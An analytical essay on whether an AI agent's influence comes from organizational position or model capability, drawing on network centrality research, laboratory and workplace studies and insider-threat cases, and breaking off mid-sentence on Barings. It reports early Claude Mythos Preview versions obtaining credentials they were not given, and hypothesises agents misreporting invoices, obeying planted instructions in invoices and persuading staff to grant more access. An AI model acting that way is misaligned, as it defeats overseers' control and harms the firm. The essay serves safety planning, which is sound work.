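# Does an AI agent's influence come from its place in an organization or from its capability?

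## Position and capability as sources of influence

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal. An organization can run the same model in several jobs at once. Suppose a firm's marketing department uses a model to draft product descriptions, and an editor reads every draft before publication. The finance department uses the same model to approve payments to suppliers, and the bank sends the money within the hour. A misplaced decimal point takes the editor half a minute to fix in marketing, but it can cost the firm $80,000 in finance. The model is equally skilled in both jobs, so the difference comes from where the firm put it.

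Different models can have different consequences in the same job. A weak model in finance might pay a forged invoice that a stronger one would catch. But if the stronger model pursued goals that conflicted with the firm's, it might find ways of moving money that the weak one never would. Which contributes more to the risk from a deployed agent, its place in the organization or its capability, and how do the two combine? The answer matters to a firm with a limited safety budget, which has to decide how much to spend on testing models before deployment and how much on restricting their access and adding people to check their work.

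### Influence, capability and position

Influence is how much an actor's behaviour changes what happens in an organization, whether or not anyone intended the change. The actor may be a person, a program or an AI agent. Under this deliberately broad definition, an agent that accidentally wipes a database has had a great deal of influence.

Capability means what a model can do at a given task when its access and instructions stay fixed. If a model fails to pay an invoice because it has no login for the bank, the failure is not evidence about its capability. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, similarly treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and the setting it works in. Even if a robot can run a warehouse unsupervised, it may not be appropriate to let it run a care home that way.

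In computer security, "capability" has another meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use some object. Some recent writing on agents uses the word similarly. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's "effective capabilities" include its credentials, its network routes and the services that will act on its behalf. This section treats all of these as position, as defined below.

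An actor's position is its place in an organization's permission graph, communication network and approval chain. The permission graph shows which accounts and programs can read, change or take control of which resources and other accounts. The communication network shows who receives and uses whose messages. The approval chain consists of the people or programs that must agree before an action takes effect.

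An agent can be central in a map of an organization's permissions and marginal in a map of its communications or approvals. Suppose a firm has a backup agent that copies every server each night. Nobody reads its messages, but its credentials can overwrite everything the firm has stored. A briefing agent in the same firm has read-only access to a few dashboards, but forty managers plan their day from its morning summary. A review agent has almost no readers and cannot edit code, but no software change goes live until it approves. A security team that looked only at permissions would worry about the backup agent and ignore the other two.

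The permission graph also has to record what credentials actually give access to, which may be more than anyone intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority does not fully describe practical influence, because a system may have technical access beyond its authorization or may sway a person who holds the right to decide. Approval chains can also look safer than they are, because a reviewer who lacks the time, information or standing to refuse adds very little protection.

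Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, divides the subject somewhat differently, into action space, autonomy and goal complexity. An agent's action space is whatever its tools let it do. Its autonomy is how far it proceeds without direction from a person or another system, which depends on its configuration. Its goal complexity is how long and intricate a task it can complete, which depends on the underlying model and its memory. Action space and autonomy depend largely on position, while goal complexity depends mostly on capability. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that tools that change something in the outside world, such as files or account balances, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. The usage figures are based on downloads, which don't confirm that anyone ran the tools.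 Still, they suggest that the typical agent's permissions have been widening while models have improved.

### Degree, betweenness and reach

Network analysis represents an organization as points connected by lines and measures how prominent each point is, which is called its centrality. By the late 1970s researchers had proposed many measures of centrality, several of them nearly impossible to interpret. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) reduced them to a few simple ideas.

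Degree is the number of direct links a point has, and Freeman took it to indicate how active the point can be in communication. Betweenness is the share of the shortest paths between other points that run through the point. Freeman took it to indicate potential for control, because anyone who passes messages on can also withhold or distort them. Closeness, Freeman's third measure, is the sum of a point's distances to all the others. A point with a small sum depends little on others to relay its messages.

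In a chain of five people, A–B–C–D–E, each person can talk only to the people next to them. The shortest path runs through C for four of the six pairs among the other people (A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E), so C's betweenness is 4. B stands between A and each of C, D and E, so B scores 3. D likewise scores 3, and the people at the ends score 0. Degree doesn't distinguish C from B, since both have two links.

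If the same five people are arranged as a star, one person (the hub) is in the middle and the other four (the leaves) can talk only to the hub. Every message between two leaves passes through the hub, so the hub lies on all six shortest paths between leaves and scores 6, while each leaf scores 0. Six is the highest possible score in a network of five. For *n* points the maximum is (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2, and dividing by it makes scores comparable across networks of different sizes. The hub of any star then scores 1, and C in the chain scores 0.67.

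Two points can be connected by several equally short paths, so the general formula for the betweenness of a point *k* adds up the fraction *g*<sub>ij</sub>(*k*)/*g*<sub>ij</sub> over every pair of other points *i* and *j*. Here *g*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of shortest paths between *i* and *j*, and *g*<sub>ij</sub>(*k*) is the number of those that run through *k*. If two people can reach each other through either of two relays, each relay counts as a half. A firm that opens a second, equally short channel around an agent therefore halves the agent's score for that pair.

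These measures are attractive for separating position from capability. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, that centrality considers only an actor's relations, not attributes such as wealth, size or authority. Replacing a brilliant hub with a dull one that has the same connections would leave the score unchanged. This is also a weakness, since the most central person is not always the most powerful. Betweenness also assumes that messages take the shortest route, which gossip, forwarded emails and copied reports often do not.

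For permissions, the more useful number is reach, which counts everything an actor can affect by following permissions, directly or through other accounts. A diagram of reach needs arrows rather than plain lines, because permission usually runs one way. Suppose an agent can write to a folder of scripts. Each night a server runs those scripts under the payroll account, which can change the salary table and send payment files to the bank. The agent has one direct permission, but its reach is four: the folder, the payroll account, the salary table and the payment files. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that to find out whether a user could get at a file, one has to check whether the user has access, then whether the user can change who has access, then whether the user can change who may change it, and so on.

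Definitions differ on which resources to count as within an agent's reach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, describes approaches that count every resource a subject can access within the permission graph. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* limits the "blast radius" of a mistake to what it can affect before somebody has to make a new authorization decision. If a person must approve every script before the server runs it, the agent in the payroll example still has the same four things downstream in the permission graph, but its blast radius shrinks to one folder. The difference between the two counts is a fair measure of how much the approval chain limits the agent's reach, provided that the approver actually reviews the scripts.

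### Least privilege and separation of duties

Two old security rules are, in effect, rules about position. Least privilege gives an account only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intent. Separation of duties requires two or more independent parties for a sensitive action. David Clark and David Wilson gave the classic commercial version in 1987. In their purchasing example, authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice, and authorizing the payment are four different people's jobs. One person with all four jobs could pay an imaginary supplier, but with four people the same fraud needs a conspiracy. Both rules have drawbacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organization's account of a year with internal agents,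 in which broad permissions let small mistakes grow large, while permissions that were too narrow left agents reasoning from incomplete information.

### Three ways an agent does harm

An agent can do harm by mistake, as when the payments agent reads 8,000.00 as 800,000. An outsider can hijack it, for instance by hiding an instruction in a supplier's invoice to change the supplier's bank details. The agent can also pursue an aim its operator did not give it. For example, the firm wants correct accounts, but training has left the model with a preference for a short list of open invoices, so it marks disputed ones as settled.

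The division adapts one from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In a mistake nobody does. In misuse it is the human user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Hijacking is a relative of misuse in which the person with bad intent need not be a user at all. (They also have a class of structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault.)

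Greater capability raises some of these risks and lowers others. It should reduce mistakes, and Shah and colleagues list improving AI capabilities first among their remedies for mistakes. Their other remedies concern the AI's position: keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, verifying its actions before they take effect, and deploying it in stages.

The effect of capability on hijacking is less clear. A better model may recognise a planted instruction that a weaker one would follow, but once fooled it can do more for the attacker. The effect of position is easier to reason about. Stein observes that an agent meets more planted instructions if it reads the open web, and can act on them only if it has tools to act. An agent also becomes a more valuable target as it gains authority, according to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which contrasts a read-only code summarizer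 with an agent that can change security-sensitive code. The two do differ in permissions, but if engineers act on the summaries without opening the code, an attacker who corrupts the summarizer can still accomplish a good deal through those engineers.

Capability probably makes an agent's unwanted aims more dangerous, because it takes skill to get around a control and to hide the plan. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at that point, as the best-aligned model it had released and also as likely the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder climbs, where a slip is worse. The model took reckless or destructive actions less often than earlier models did, but the consequences tended to be more dramatic. In several cases,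 early versions searched a computer's low-level process data and obtained credentials that the company had chosen not to give them. Anthropic was fairly confident that these versions were trying to finish an assigned task by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden goal, so their behavior falls somewhere between a mistake and an unwanted aim.

There is some evidence against assuming that a more capable model's failures will look like scheming. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's errors into bias, which pushes in the same direction every time, and variance, which scatters. On a synthetic task in which models of different sizes learned to imitate an optimizer, larger models had much less bias, while variance fell more slowly. The remaining errors were therefore more like noise than like the steady pursuit of a wrong target. However, a synthetic task is very different from the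 work of an agent with access to a payroll system, and random errors by a powerful agent can still do serious harm.

Position has a more uniform effect than capability does. Wider permissions, more readers and fewer approvers increase the damage from all three kinds of harm, although an agent that sees too little may make more mistakes.

### Comparisons that could answer the question

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of position is to test the same model in different jobs. If it has the same faults and instructions in a marketing job and a payments job, any difference in the damage it does comes from the job. The result holds only for that model. A weak model might do little harm in any job, which would make position look unimportant.

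An experiment can isolate the effect of capability by putting a weak model and a strong one in the same payments job, with the same credentials and the same reviewer. However, if the job chosen for the comparison is harmless, the models will look alike.

An experiment can vary capability and position together. Testing two models in two jobs gives four combinations, which researchers can compare to see whether the effect of a better model depends on its position. This design takes more runs than varying either factor alone, and researchers must be free to put a questionable agent in a sensitive position, which in practice means using a simulation.

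Real incidents rarely offer any of these comparisons. Each involves one agent in one position and has one outcome, so the claim that a narrower credential would have prevented it is an inference, though often a good one. Comparing many incidents is also difficult, because organizations do not assign positions at random. Anthropic wrote that its staff found Mythos Preview unusually reliable and so used it more broadly, with greater access and less frequent human involvement than they had allowed earlier models. When more capable models are given more access in this way, either capability or position could explain worse accidents with newer models. For any case, it therefore helps to ask what stayed fixed and what varied before attributing the outcome to position or capability.

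### Why "more" has no single meaning

Even perfect comparisons might not show whether position or capability contributes more to an agent's influence, because the two may multiply rather than add. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes permission scope as the point where abstract capability becomes potential damage. Stein similarly argues that the model determines how strongly an agent tends to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency leads to a harmful act.

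In a simple model, the expected loss from one attempt to divert money is the chance that the attempt succeeds times the money within reach.

| | Marketing job ($10,000 within reach) | Payments job ($1,000,000 within reach) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (1% chance) | $100 | $10,000 |
| Stronger model (4% chance) | $400 | $40,000 |

The stronger model adds $300 in marketing and $30,000 in payments. Because the amount depends on the department, neither figure measures the effect of capability alone.

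No one can divide the $40,000 in the bottom right corner into a part due to the job and a part due to the model, either. Moving the stronger model to marketing would eliminate 99% of the loss, and replacing it with the weaker model in payments would eliminate 75%. These shares add up to 174%. In epidemiology, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributed to several exposures can likewise sum to more than 100%. If a case of illness requires two exposures together, removing either one prevents it, so the case counts toward both fractions.

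Ratios give a more consistent comparison, because changing the model multiplies the loss by 4 in either job and changing the job multiplies it by 100 for either model. By this measure, position matters more in this table, but the result depends on the range of jobs and models included. If the payments job were capped at $20,000, moving from marketing to payments would only double the loss, and capability would matter more. Similarly, in a survey of firms that all gave their agents much the same access, nearly all the variation in losses would come from the models, however dangerous that access was. A claim that position contributes more than capability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which positions and models are being compared.

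Multiplying position by capability assumes that the two are independent, and they may not be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises anyone who sets permissions to consider that a highly capable system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more. Suppose the stronger model in the marketing job persuades a colleague to give it a login that puts $100,000 within reach. Its expected loss rises from $400 to $4,000, which is forty times the weaker model's. Capability clearly accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of ten could be attributed to position, because the login gives the agent more access, or to capability, because the agent got the login through persuasion.

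## Influence among people in a laboratory experiment and a newspaper company

Organizational researchers asked whether influence comes from a person's place in an organization or from ability decades before anyone deployed an AI agent. The question is hard to answer by observation, because people have some say in where they end up. If everyone in an office takes their hardest problems to the same engineer, they may follow her advice because it is good or because they are used to asking her, and an observer can't tell which. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning people their places.

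### Four ways to pass notes

For *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, Leavitt (1949) ran an experiment with one hundred undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. (Later researchers usually cite the version he published as a journal article in 1951.) He seated the students around a table in groups of five, separated them with partitions, and did not allow them to talk. Each student had a card showing five symbols out of a possible six. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and the group had to find it by passing written notes through slots in the partitions. A student who thought he knew the answer threw a switch, and the round ended when all five had done so. Each group played fifteen rounds.

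Leavitt created four patterns by blocking some of the slots. In the circle, everyone could exchange notes with two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link missing. In the wheel, one person could exchange notes with all four of the others, who could exchange notes only with him. The Y fell between the chain and the wheel, since its most central person had three contacts, one of whom had a further contact. Five groups worked in each pattern, and no student took part twice.

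Every pattern needed at least eight notes, four to bring everyone's information to one person and four to send out the answer. The groups' behaviour still differed a great deal. After the last round, Leavitt asked each student whether the group had had a leader and, if so, who it was.

| Pattern | Students (of 25) who named the most central person as leader | Lead in centrality over the next most central person | Fewest notes in a correct round (average of five groups) |
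|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | No central person | 0 | 19.6 |
| Chain | 12 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
| Y | 17 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Wheel | 23 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Each person's centrality score in the table is the sum of all the distances in the pattern divided by the total of that person's distances to the others. In the chain, all the distances add up to 40 and the middle person's to 6, so he scores 6.7. The people on either side of him score 5.7. Leavitt thought this gap, more than the score itself, determined how clearly a group recognised a leader. In the circle, where everyone scores the same, only thirteen students named a leader, and between them they picked people in all five places.

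Leavitt chose which seat held the central place and changed it from one group to the next, so a clever or forceful student had no better chance of becoming the hub than a slow or shy one. He describes moving the places around, not drawing lots, so the assignment was not strictly random, but it is hard to see how abler students could have ended up in the centre more often. Only place varied, while the task, instructions and group size stayed fixed and ability was about equal on average across places.

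The 25 students in each pattern sat in only five groups, so the effective sample is smaller than 25. The result for the wheel is still strong. Only two students failed to name the hub, so at least three of the five members in every wheel group named him. If the most capable member always became the leader and was equally likely to be in any seat, the probability that the hub would lead all five groups would be (1/5)<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 3,125.

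Students in the middle could end up with responsibility they did not want. In some chain groups, the central person tried to avoid it by passing all the information to a neighbour for a decision. This occasionally worked, but the notes from at least one group show him gradually realising that the others depended on him anyway.

### What the hub's ability changed

Being named leader is a limited test of influence, because each puzzle had the same right answer whoever announced it. The man at the center of a wheel-shaped network sent about 64 of the 65 answers that passed through his group over the fifteen rounds. But if he only relayed what anyone would have worked out, he changed little except the speed. His own contribution was easier to see when he got the answer wrong.

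One hub repeatedly misled his group. Many students saved time by writing down the one symbol missing from their card instead of the five on it. This hub apparently mistook the missing symbols for answers, threw his own switch and passed the wrong answer to everyone else. His group took several rounds to recover. Across the five wheel groups, the number of errors ranged from 0 to 34, with a median of 4. A person at the rim with the same misunderstanding could have misled only the hub directly. So who led depended on their place in the network, but the leader's ability had a large effect on how well the group did.

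Ability had less effect when the person was at the edge of a network. In both circle groups where someone thought of writing only the missing symbol, the whole group adopted the method. The idea arose in all five chain groups, but only one adopted it completely, as did one of the four wheel groups where it arose and none of the three Y groups. In one wheel group, a member who suggested the method was ordered not to use it. These numbers are small, and Leavitt called the finding suggestive, but they fit the idea that a good method spreads less easily when a few people control the channels of communication.

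Leavitt also expected people with only one contact to accept answers uncritically, since they had nothing to check them against. Circle groups corrected 61% of their errors and chain groups only about 37%, as he would have predicted. The wheel groups' figures work out to about 78%, which does not fit his expectation, though one confused group distorts them.

The experiment probably understates how much ability affects influence, because the

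participants were all undergraduates at a selective technical university and the puzzle was easy. The students solved four similar puzzles alone before the group work began, but Leavitt did not report whether the better solvers led more often or led better. If he had mixed mathematicians with people who could not read the symbols, differences in ability between the people at the hub might have mattered far more. The comparison between positions would have come out much the same, because people at the rim of a wheel can get answers only through the hub.

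### When the middle is a bad place to be

Leavitt's hubs shared information, which a person can pass on and still have. In bargaining, a deal with one partner may rule out a deal with another. In 1983 Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi published experiments and simulations in which people bargained along the links of a network, and the most central people did not do better than the others. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, proposed a measure of centrality that could account for these results.

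One of the bargaining networks was in effect the same five-person chain, A–B–C–D–E. Any two neighbours could agree on how to split 24 points, but each person could make only one deal per round. Some other pairs could split eight points, but Bonacich left those deals out of the analysis. C is the most central person by every conventional measure, followed by B and D.

However, C can trade only with B or D, and both have another option. If C asks B for too much, B can trade with A, who has no other good partner and will accept a poor offer. D can do the same with E. Five people can make at most two deals in a round, so someone always goes without, and B and D can make sure it is one of the others. In the experiment, B and D kept an average of 13.97 of the 24 points when they dealt with C, leaving C about ten, and 15.43 when they dealt with A or E. Computer simulations of this chain and three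 larger networks showed the same order, with the people next to the edge doing best.

In Bonacich's measure, each person's score depends on the scores of the people they have links with:

*c*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *R*<sub>ij</sub>(α + β*c*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *R*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if *i* and *j* have a link and 0 if they do not. The number α only sets the scale, so it can be 1. The number β determines how a contact's score affects one's own. Links to people with high scores raise one's own score if β is positive and lower it if β is negative. If β is zero, the score is the number of links.

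The chain is symmetrical, so B and D have the same score, as do A and E. The formula then gives three equations:

- *c*<sub>A</sub> = 1 + β*c*<sub>B</sub>
- *c*<sub>B</sub> = 2 + β(*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>C</sub>)
- *c*<sub>C</sub> = 2 + 2β*c*<sub>B</sub>

Substituting the equations for A and C into the one for B gives *c*<sub>B</sub> = (2 + 3β)/(1 − 3β²), and then *c*<sub>C</sub> = (2 + 4β)/(1 − 3β²). The numerators differ only by β, so C scores higher than B when β is positive and lower when β is negative, as long as β lies between about −0.58 and 0.58, the limits that Bonacich's method sets for this network.

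| Place in the chain | β = 0.4 | β = 0 | β = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (C) | 6.9 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Next to the middle (B and D) | 6.2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ends (A and E) | 3.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

A positive β suits the exchange of information, because well-informed contacts have more to tell. It can also represent the probability that a person who receives a message passes it to any given contact. If that probability is 0.4, a message that C sends to both neighbours leads to an expected 6.9 transmissions in total, including those that return the message to the person who just sent it. A negative β suits bargaining, where it helps to deal with people who have few alternatives.

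The analyst has to decide which kind of network it is and choose the sign of β accordingly, and Bonacich already knew how the bargaining had turned out. In the seven-person network the scores were the same for every β, so he had to change the way the outermost people counted, a solution he called ad hoc. He also warned that the scores can be very misleading unless people are equal in other relevant respects, such as their rights and duties or the value of what they offer. His paper is therefore good evidence that the value of a place depends on what passes along its links, but it doesn't estimate how much a skilled negotiator in C could recover.

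### Influence in a newspaper company

*The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, a follow-up to this laboratory work, describes the design as leaving out the complexities of large groups. In a real company, people have histories, friends and job titles, and they exchange many different things at once.

In *Being in the Right Place* (1984), Daniel Brass mapped the positions of 140 non-supervisory employees of a newspaper publisher in three networks. The workflow network connected people who passed work to one another, the communication network connected people who talked about work, and the third network connected friends. Before this study, writing on organizations had tended to treat power as a matter of a person's skills, traits or competencies, according to *Power & Influence in Organizations*, an episode about the study from the podcast Talking About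 Organizations.

Brass measured several features of each person's place in the organization. Criticality is how far the flow of work depends on someone, such as whether the press stops if a typesetter does. Transaction alternatives are the other routes work can take to or from a person. Access and control are forms of centrality that correspond roughly to closeness and betweenness in network analysis. He also looked at centrality within particular groups, including the dominant coalition, the people who in effect run an organization.

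These measures were strongly related to an employee's influence, as rated by supervisors and non-supervisors, and to promotion to supervisor. Promotion is a useful second outcome because the ratings may reflect little more than who seems well connected, whereas a promotion has consequences and appears in the company's records.

Which contacts mattered most for influence depended on the employee's job. Brass compared the technical core, the people who make the product, with employees who deal with the outside world. Contacts beyond those the work required were particularly important to the influence of people in the technical core. A press operator, for instance, might gain more influence from knowing people in other departments than from another contact in the press room.

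A position can also become more or less influential while the person in it stays the same. *Uncertainty, Social Location and Influence in Decision Making* compares people who bring information into an organization from outside with "internal stars", who are prominent in its internal communication. Those with outside contacts had more influence when the task and the environment were more uncertain. For example, a journalist with a good source at city hall may become indispensable during a scandal even if their skill as a journalist hasn't changed.

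### Do able people become central?

Brass did not assign people to their positions in the network. The editors whom everyone consults may have more influence because they are central, or they may be central because they are good editors. Their influence may also have come first, with colleagues seeking out people who already had influence with management. *Network structures of influence within organizations and implications for HRM*, a later review, distinguishes network positions that give people power from those that reflect status or existing influence. Promotions don't show which explanation is right, since good managers promote able people.

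Ibarra (1993), in *Network Centrality, Power, and Innovation Involvement*, directly compared how individual attributes, formal position and network centrality related to power, which she measured by people's involvement in innovations. For administrative innovations, such as a new way of evaluating staff, centrality mattered more. For technical innovations, she could not distinguish the effect of centrality from the effect of rank. Rank is also a position, since it determines whose approval counts, so comparing it with centrality does little to test position against ability. Still, the result for administrative innovations makes it harder to treat informal centrality as a mere by-product of a senior title.

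The largest body of evidence on personal characteristics concerns personality. In *Integrating Personality and Social Networks*, Fang, Landis and colleagues (2015) combined results from 138 independent samples. The Big Five traits (extraversion, conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and neuroticism) and self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to the social situation, together explained only 3–5% of the variation in people's network positions. Self-monitoring was the best predictor of how many colleagues sought someone out, with standardized coefficients of 0.17 in friendship and support networks and 0.15 in work and advice networks. Extraversion did not predict it significantly in either type of network.

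Fang and colleagues then compared how well two kinds of position predict success at work. One was how many people sought a person out. The other was brokerage, the extent to which a person connects others who have no direct link to each other, as C does in the chain.

| Position | Job performance | Career success |
|---|---|---|
| Sought out for friendship or support | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Sought out for work or advice | 0.19 | 0.19 |
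| Broker in friendship or support | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Broker in work or advice | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 |

A coefficient of 0.19 means that someone one standard deviation more sought after than average would be expected to perform about a fifth of a standard deviation better. Being sought out and brokerage together explained about 4% of the variation in performance in networks of work and advice. These effects are modest, whereas Leavitt's hubs almost always became leaders. The outcomes also differ, since a person can perform well or earn a high salary without having much influence. The estimate for career success is less stable than the others, because including one very large study of investment bankers raises it from 0.19 to 0.36.

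Personality alone probably doesn't produce the link between being sought out for advice and performing well. The best combination of all six traits correlates at only about 0.22 with being sought out for work or advice. To create an association of 0.19 by itself, that combination would have to correlate with job performance at about 0.87 (0.19/0.22), which is higher than anyone should expect from a personality test. Fang and colleagues found that personality also predicted performance and career success after accounting for network position, and that some of its effects occurred through position.

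The meta-analysis did not include ability. Suppose that skill correlates at 0.44 both with being asked for advice and with performance, and that being asked for advice has no effect on performance. The two would still correlate at 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19. A correlation of 0.44 between skill and being asked for advice seems quite plausible, because people generally prefer to ask someone who knows. The field studies therefore don't show how much of the apparent effect of position is due to ability. The laboratory evidence that position has its own effect is much better, but it comes from a simple task.

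Equally able people do not always get equally good positions. In an earlier study of an advertising firm, Ibarra found that men appeared to gain more in the network than women did from similar personal and positional resources. Women tended to get friendship and support from other women, and to go to men for access that helped them in their work. Ability can therefore help people gain a position, but how much it helps also depends on their colleagues' habits and preferences.

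### From employees to software agents

An administrator who sets up an AI agent decides which credentials it receives, whose messages reach it and who must approve its actions. This is more like Leavitt opening and closing slots than a newspaper employee building up contacts over ten years. The administrator can also replace the agent overnight and leave its position exactly as it was, which no employer can do with staff. If a firm upgrades the model behind its payments agent, the new model inherits the bank login, the approval limit and the colleagues who rely on its reports. If the payments and controls stayed similar, the firm would learn more about capability by comparing losses before and after the upgrade than Brass could have learned from a promotion.

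Ability can still lead to position, but mostly through decisions by the people who deploy the agent, as when Anthropic's staff gave Claude Mythos Preview wider access. A survey of deployed agents would therefore have the same problem as the newspaper study.

The ideas of criticality and alternatives apply well to AI agents. Suppose only one agent in a firm can do the month-end accounts. If it starts making strange entries on the 30th, the finance director may hesitate to switch it off, even though the agent has made no threat and has no interest in staying on. If a clerk still knows how to close the accounts, the director has an alternative. The bargaining experiments suggest looking for such alternatives as well as counting an agent's links.

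Bonacich's measure also has a natural use in a permission graph. One of his examples is a hierarchy in which A commands B, and B commands C and D. With β at zero, B scores 2 and A scores 1, because only direct subordinates count. Above 0.5, A overtakes B. Bonacich interprets β here as the chance that a subordinate successfully passes on a command. People misunderstand orders, forget them and refuse them, but a server that receives a valid credential will nearly always do as instructed, so β should be close to 1. At exactly 1, A scores 3 and B scores 2, which is the reach of each. (In a graph with several routes to the same resource, the score would count that resource more than once.)

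Friendship, one of the three networks at the newspaper, applies poorly to software agents, which have no real equivalent of the lunch at which someone in advertising hears about a vacancy. Employees may grow fond of an agent or confide in it, but the readers and information it gains that way already belong in the communication network.

Reputation differs more subtly between people and agents. A person's reputation rests on their record and usually follows them to their next job, while an agent's may attach to its displayed name. If the briefing agent has been right for a year, forty managers may still trust it the morning after the firm replaces the underlying model. They would be trusting the new model because of the old one's record, so the agent's place in the organization would keep its influence even if the capability that earned it was gone.

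People also react to a dull position. On a scale from 0 to 100, the people at the hub in Leavitt's experiment rated their enjoyment of the job at 97 on average, while the averages for the four positions at the rim ranged from 20 to 42.5. In an extra trial with graduate students who knew Leavitt, the two at the ends of a chain pulled down the partition between them and talked aloud despite orders not to. Software agents sometimes leave their assigned channels too, as early versions of Mythos Preview did, but boredom is not the obvious explanation.

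The biggest difference between these people and an AI agent may be that the agent's position can let it act without persuading anyone. The person at the hub of Leavitt's network could only send notes, and his mistakes spread because four other people believed him. A newspaper employee with many contacts still had to persuade someone. An agent with permission to delete a database can delete it without anyone's agreement, so studies of who talks to whom are a poor guide to the harm it could do with that permission alone.

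## Insiders who caused harm with ordinary access

Employees sometimes have permissions that let them do damage without persuading anyone. In the fall of 1996, two credit union employees began altering people's credit reports for money. Updating those reports was part of their job, so they didn't need to break into any system. They removed signs of bad credit and invented signs of good credit, and the fraud losses exceeded $215,000.

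*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined this case and 22 others from banking and finance. Most of the insiders needed little beyond the access their jobs gave them. The study was a joint project of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. A second report from the project (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covered 49 acts of computer sabotage. Most of those saboteurs, by contrast, were technical staff.

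### Fraud and sabotage

Both reports define an insider as a current or former employee or contractor who deliberately misused or exceeded their access. The researchers found cases from 1996 to 2002 by searching news and court databases and the Secret Service's computer fraud investigations. They selected cases for the 2004 report by industry, which gave them 15 frauds, four thefts of intellectual property and four acts of sabotage. The 2005 report covers 49 cases in which the insider mainly wanted to sabotage the organization or hurt a particular person. About four of these were in banking and finance, and they are probably the same four acts of sabotage as in the 2004 report.

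| | Banking and finance (2004) | Sabotage (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 23 incidents, 26 insiders | 49 incidents |
| Insiders in technical jobs | 23% | 86% |
| Insiders with administrator rights | 17% | 57% (when hired) |
| Simple methods | 87% used ordinary user commands | 61% used only simple methods |
| Still authorized at the time | 78% | 43% |

The 87% and 61% figures for simple methods are not quite comparable. Only the 87% includes cases in which the insider also did something more technical, while the 61% counts more kinds of method as simple, such as taking advantage of poor physical security. The 2004 report is also inconsistent about how many insiders held technical jobs. Its 23% works out to six people, but according to its text only four did, and those four committed the four acts of sabotage. By either count, most of the bank insiders were not technical staff.

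Among the bank insiders, access seems to have been harder to get than skill. A clerk who can already change an account needs to know which field to change, and the employer has usually taught them that. Insiders with little skill could still cause large losses. The insider cost the organization more than $500,000 in 30% of the banking cases, compared with about 11% of the sabotage cases, presumably because so many bank employees work close to money.

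However, neither report compares the insiders with colleagues who did nothing wrong, so these percentages don't show that technical staff are less dangerous than clerks. For example, if technical staff made up 10% of bank employees and 23% of the insiders, they would offend about 2.7 times as often as everyone else.

The sabotage figures are even harder to interpret, because companies give administrator rights to people who know how to administer computers. The 86% could therefore reflect either skill or access. It could also reflect the sample, since 63% of the affected organizations were in information and telecommunications, which employ many technical staff.

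Only 43% of the saboteurs still had authorized access when they attacked. Another 26% had left, but their employers had neglected to shut off their access. The remaining 31% attacked after their employers had disabled it. Across the whole sample, a third of the saboteurs used someone else's username and password, and a fifth used an unauthorized account they had created. Of the 26 organizations for which Keeney and colleagues had information, 65% did not change the passwords to shared accounts when an employee left, so a former administrator who remembered one could still use some of the access that came with the position.

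Before attacking, some saboteurs also used their skill and standing to make their positions more dangerous. A system administrator at a defense manufacturer had built the company's network and ran it alone. Angry about his shrinking role, he moved the software that supported manufacturing onto one server and intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his coworkers, a program he had planted deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. Writing the program took technical skill, but the deletion did so much damage because he had already made sure there was no other copy.

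### Nick Leeson's two jobs

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of unauthorized trading by Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore. The British government published the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), that July. Leeson's case is useful because the inquiry and later court proceedings documented both his abilities and what his position allowed him to do.

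Leeson joined Barings in 1989, mainly to work on settlements, and moved to Singapore in April 1992, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*. Barings allowed him to carry out clients' orders and to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. If a contract on the Nikkei, an index of Japanese shares, was slightly cheaper in Singapore, he could buy there and sell in Osaka. A later fall in the Nikkei would cost him money on one contract and make him about as much on the other, so Barings considered the business nearly riskless. But he was making large bets on which way Japanese markets would move and keeping them in account 88888.

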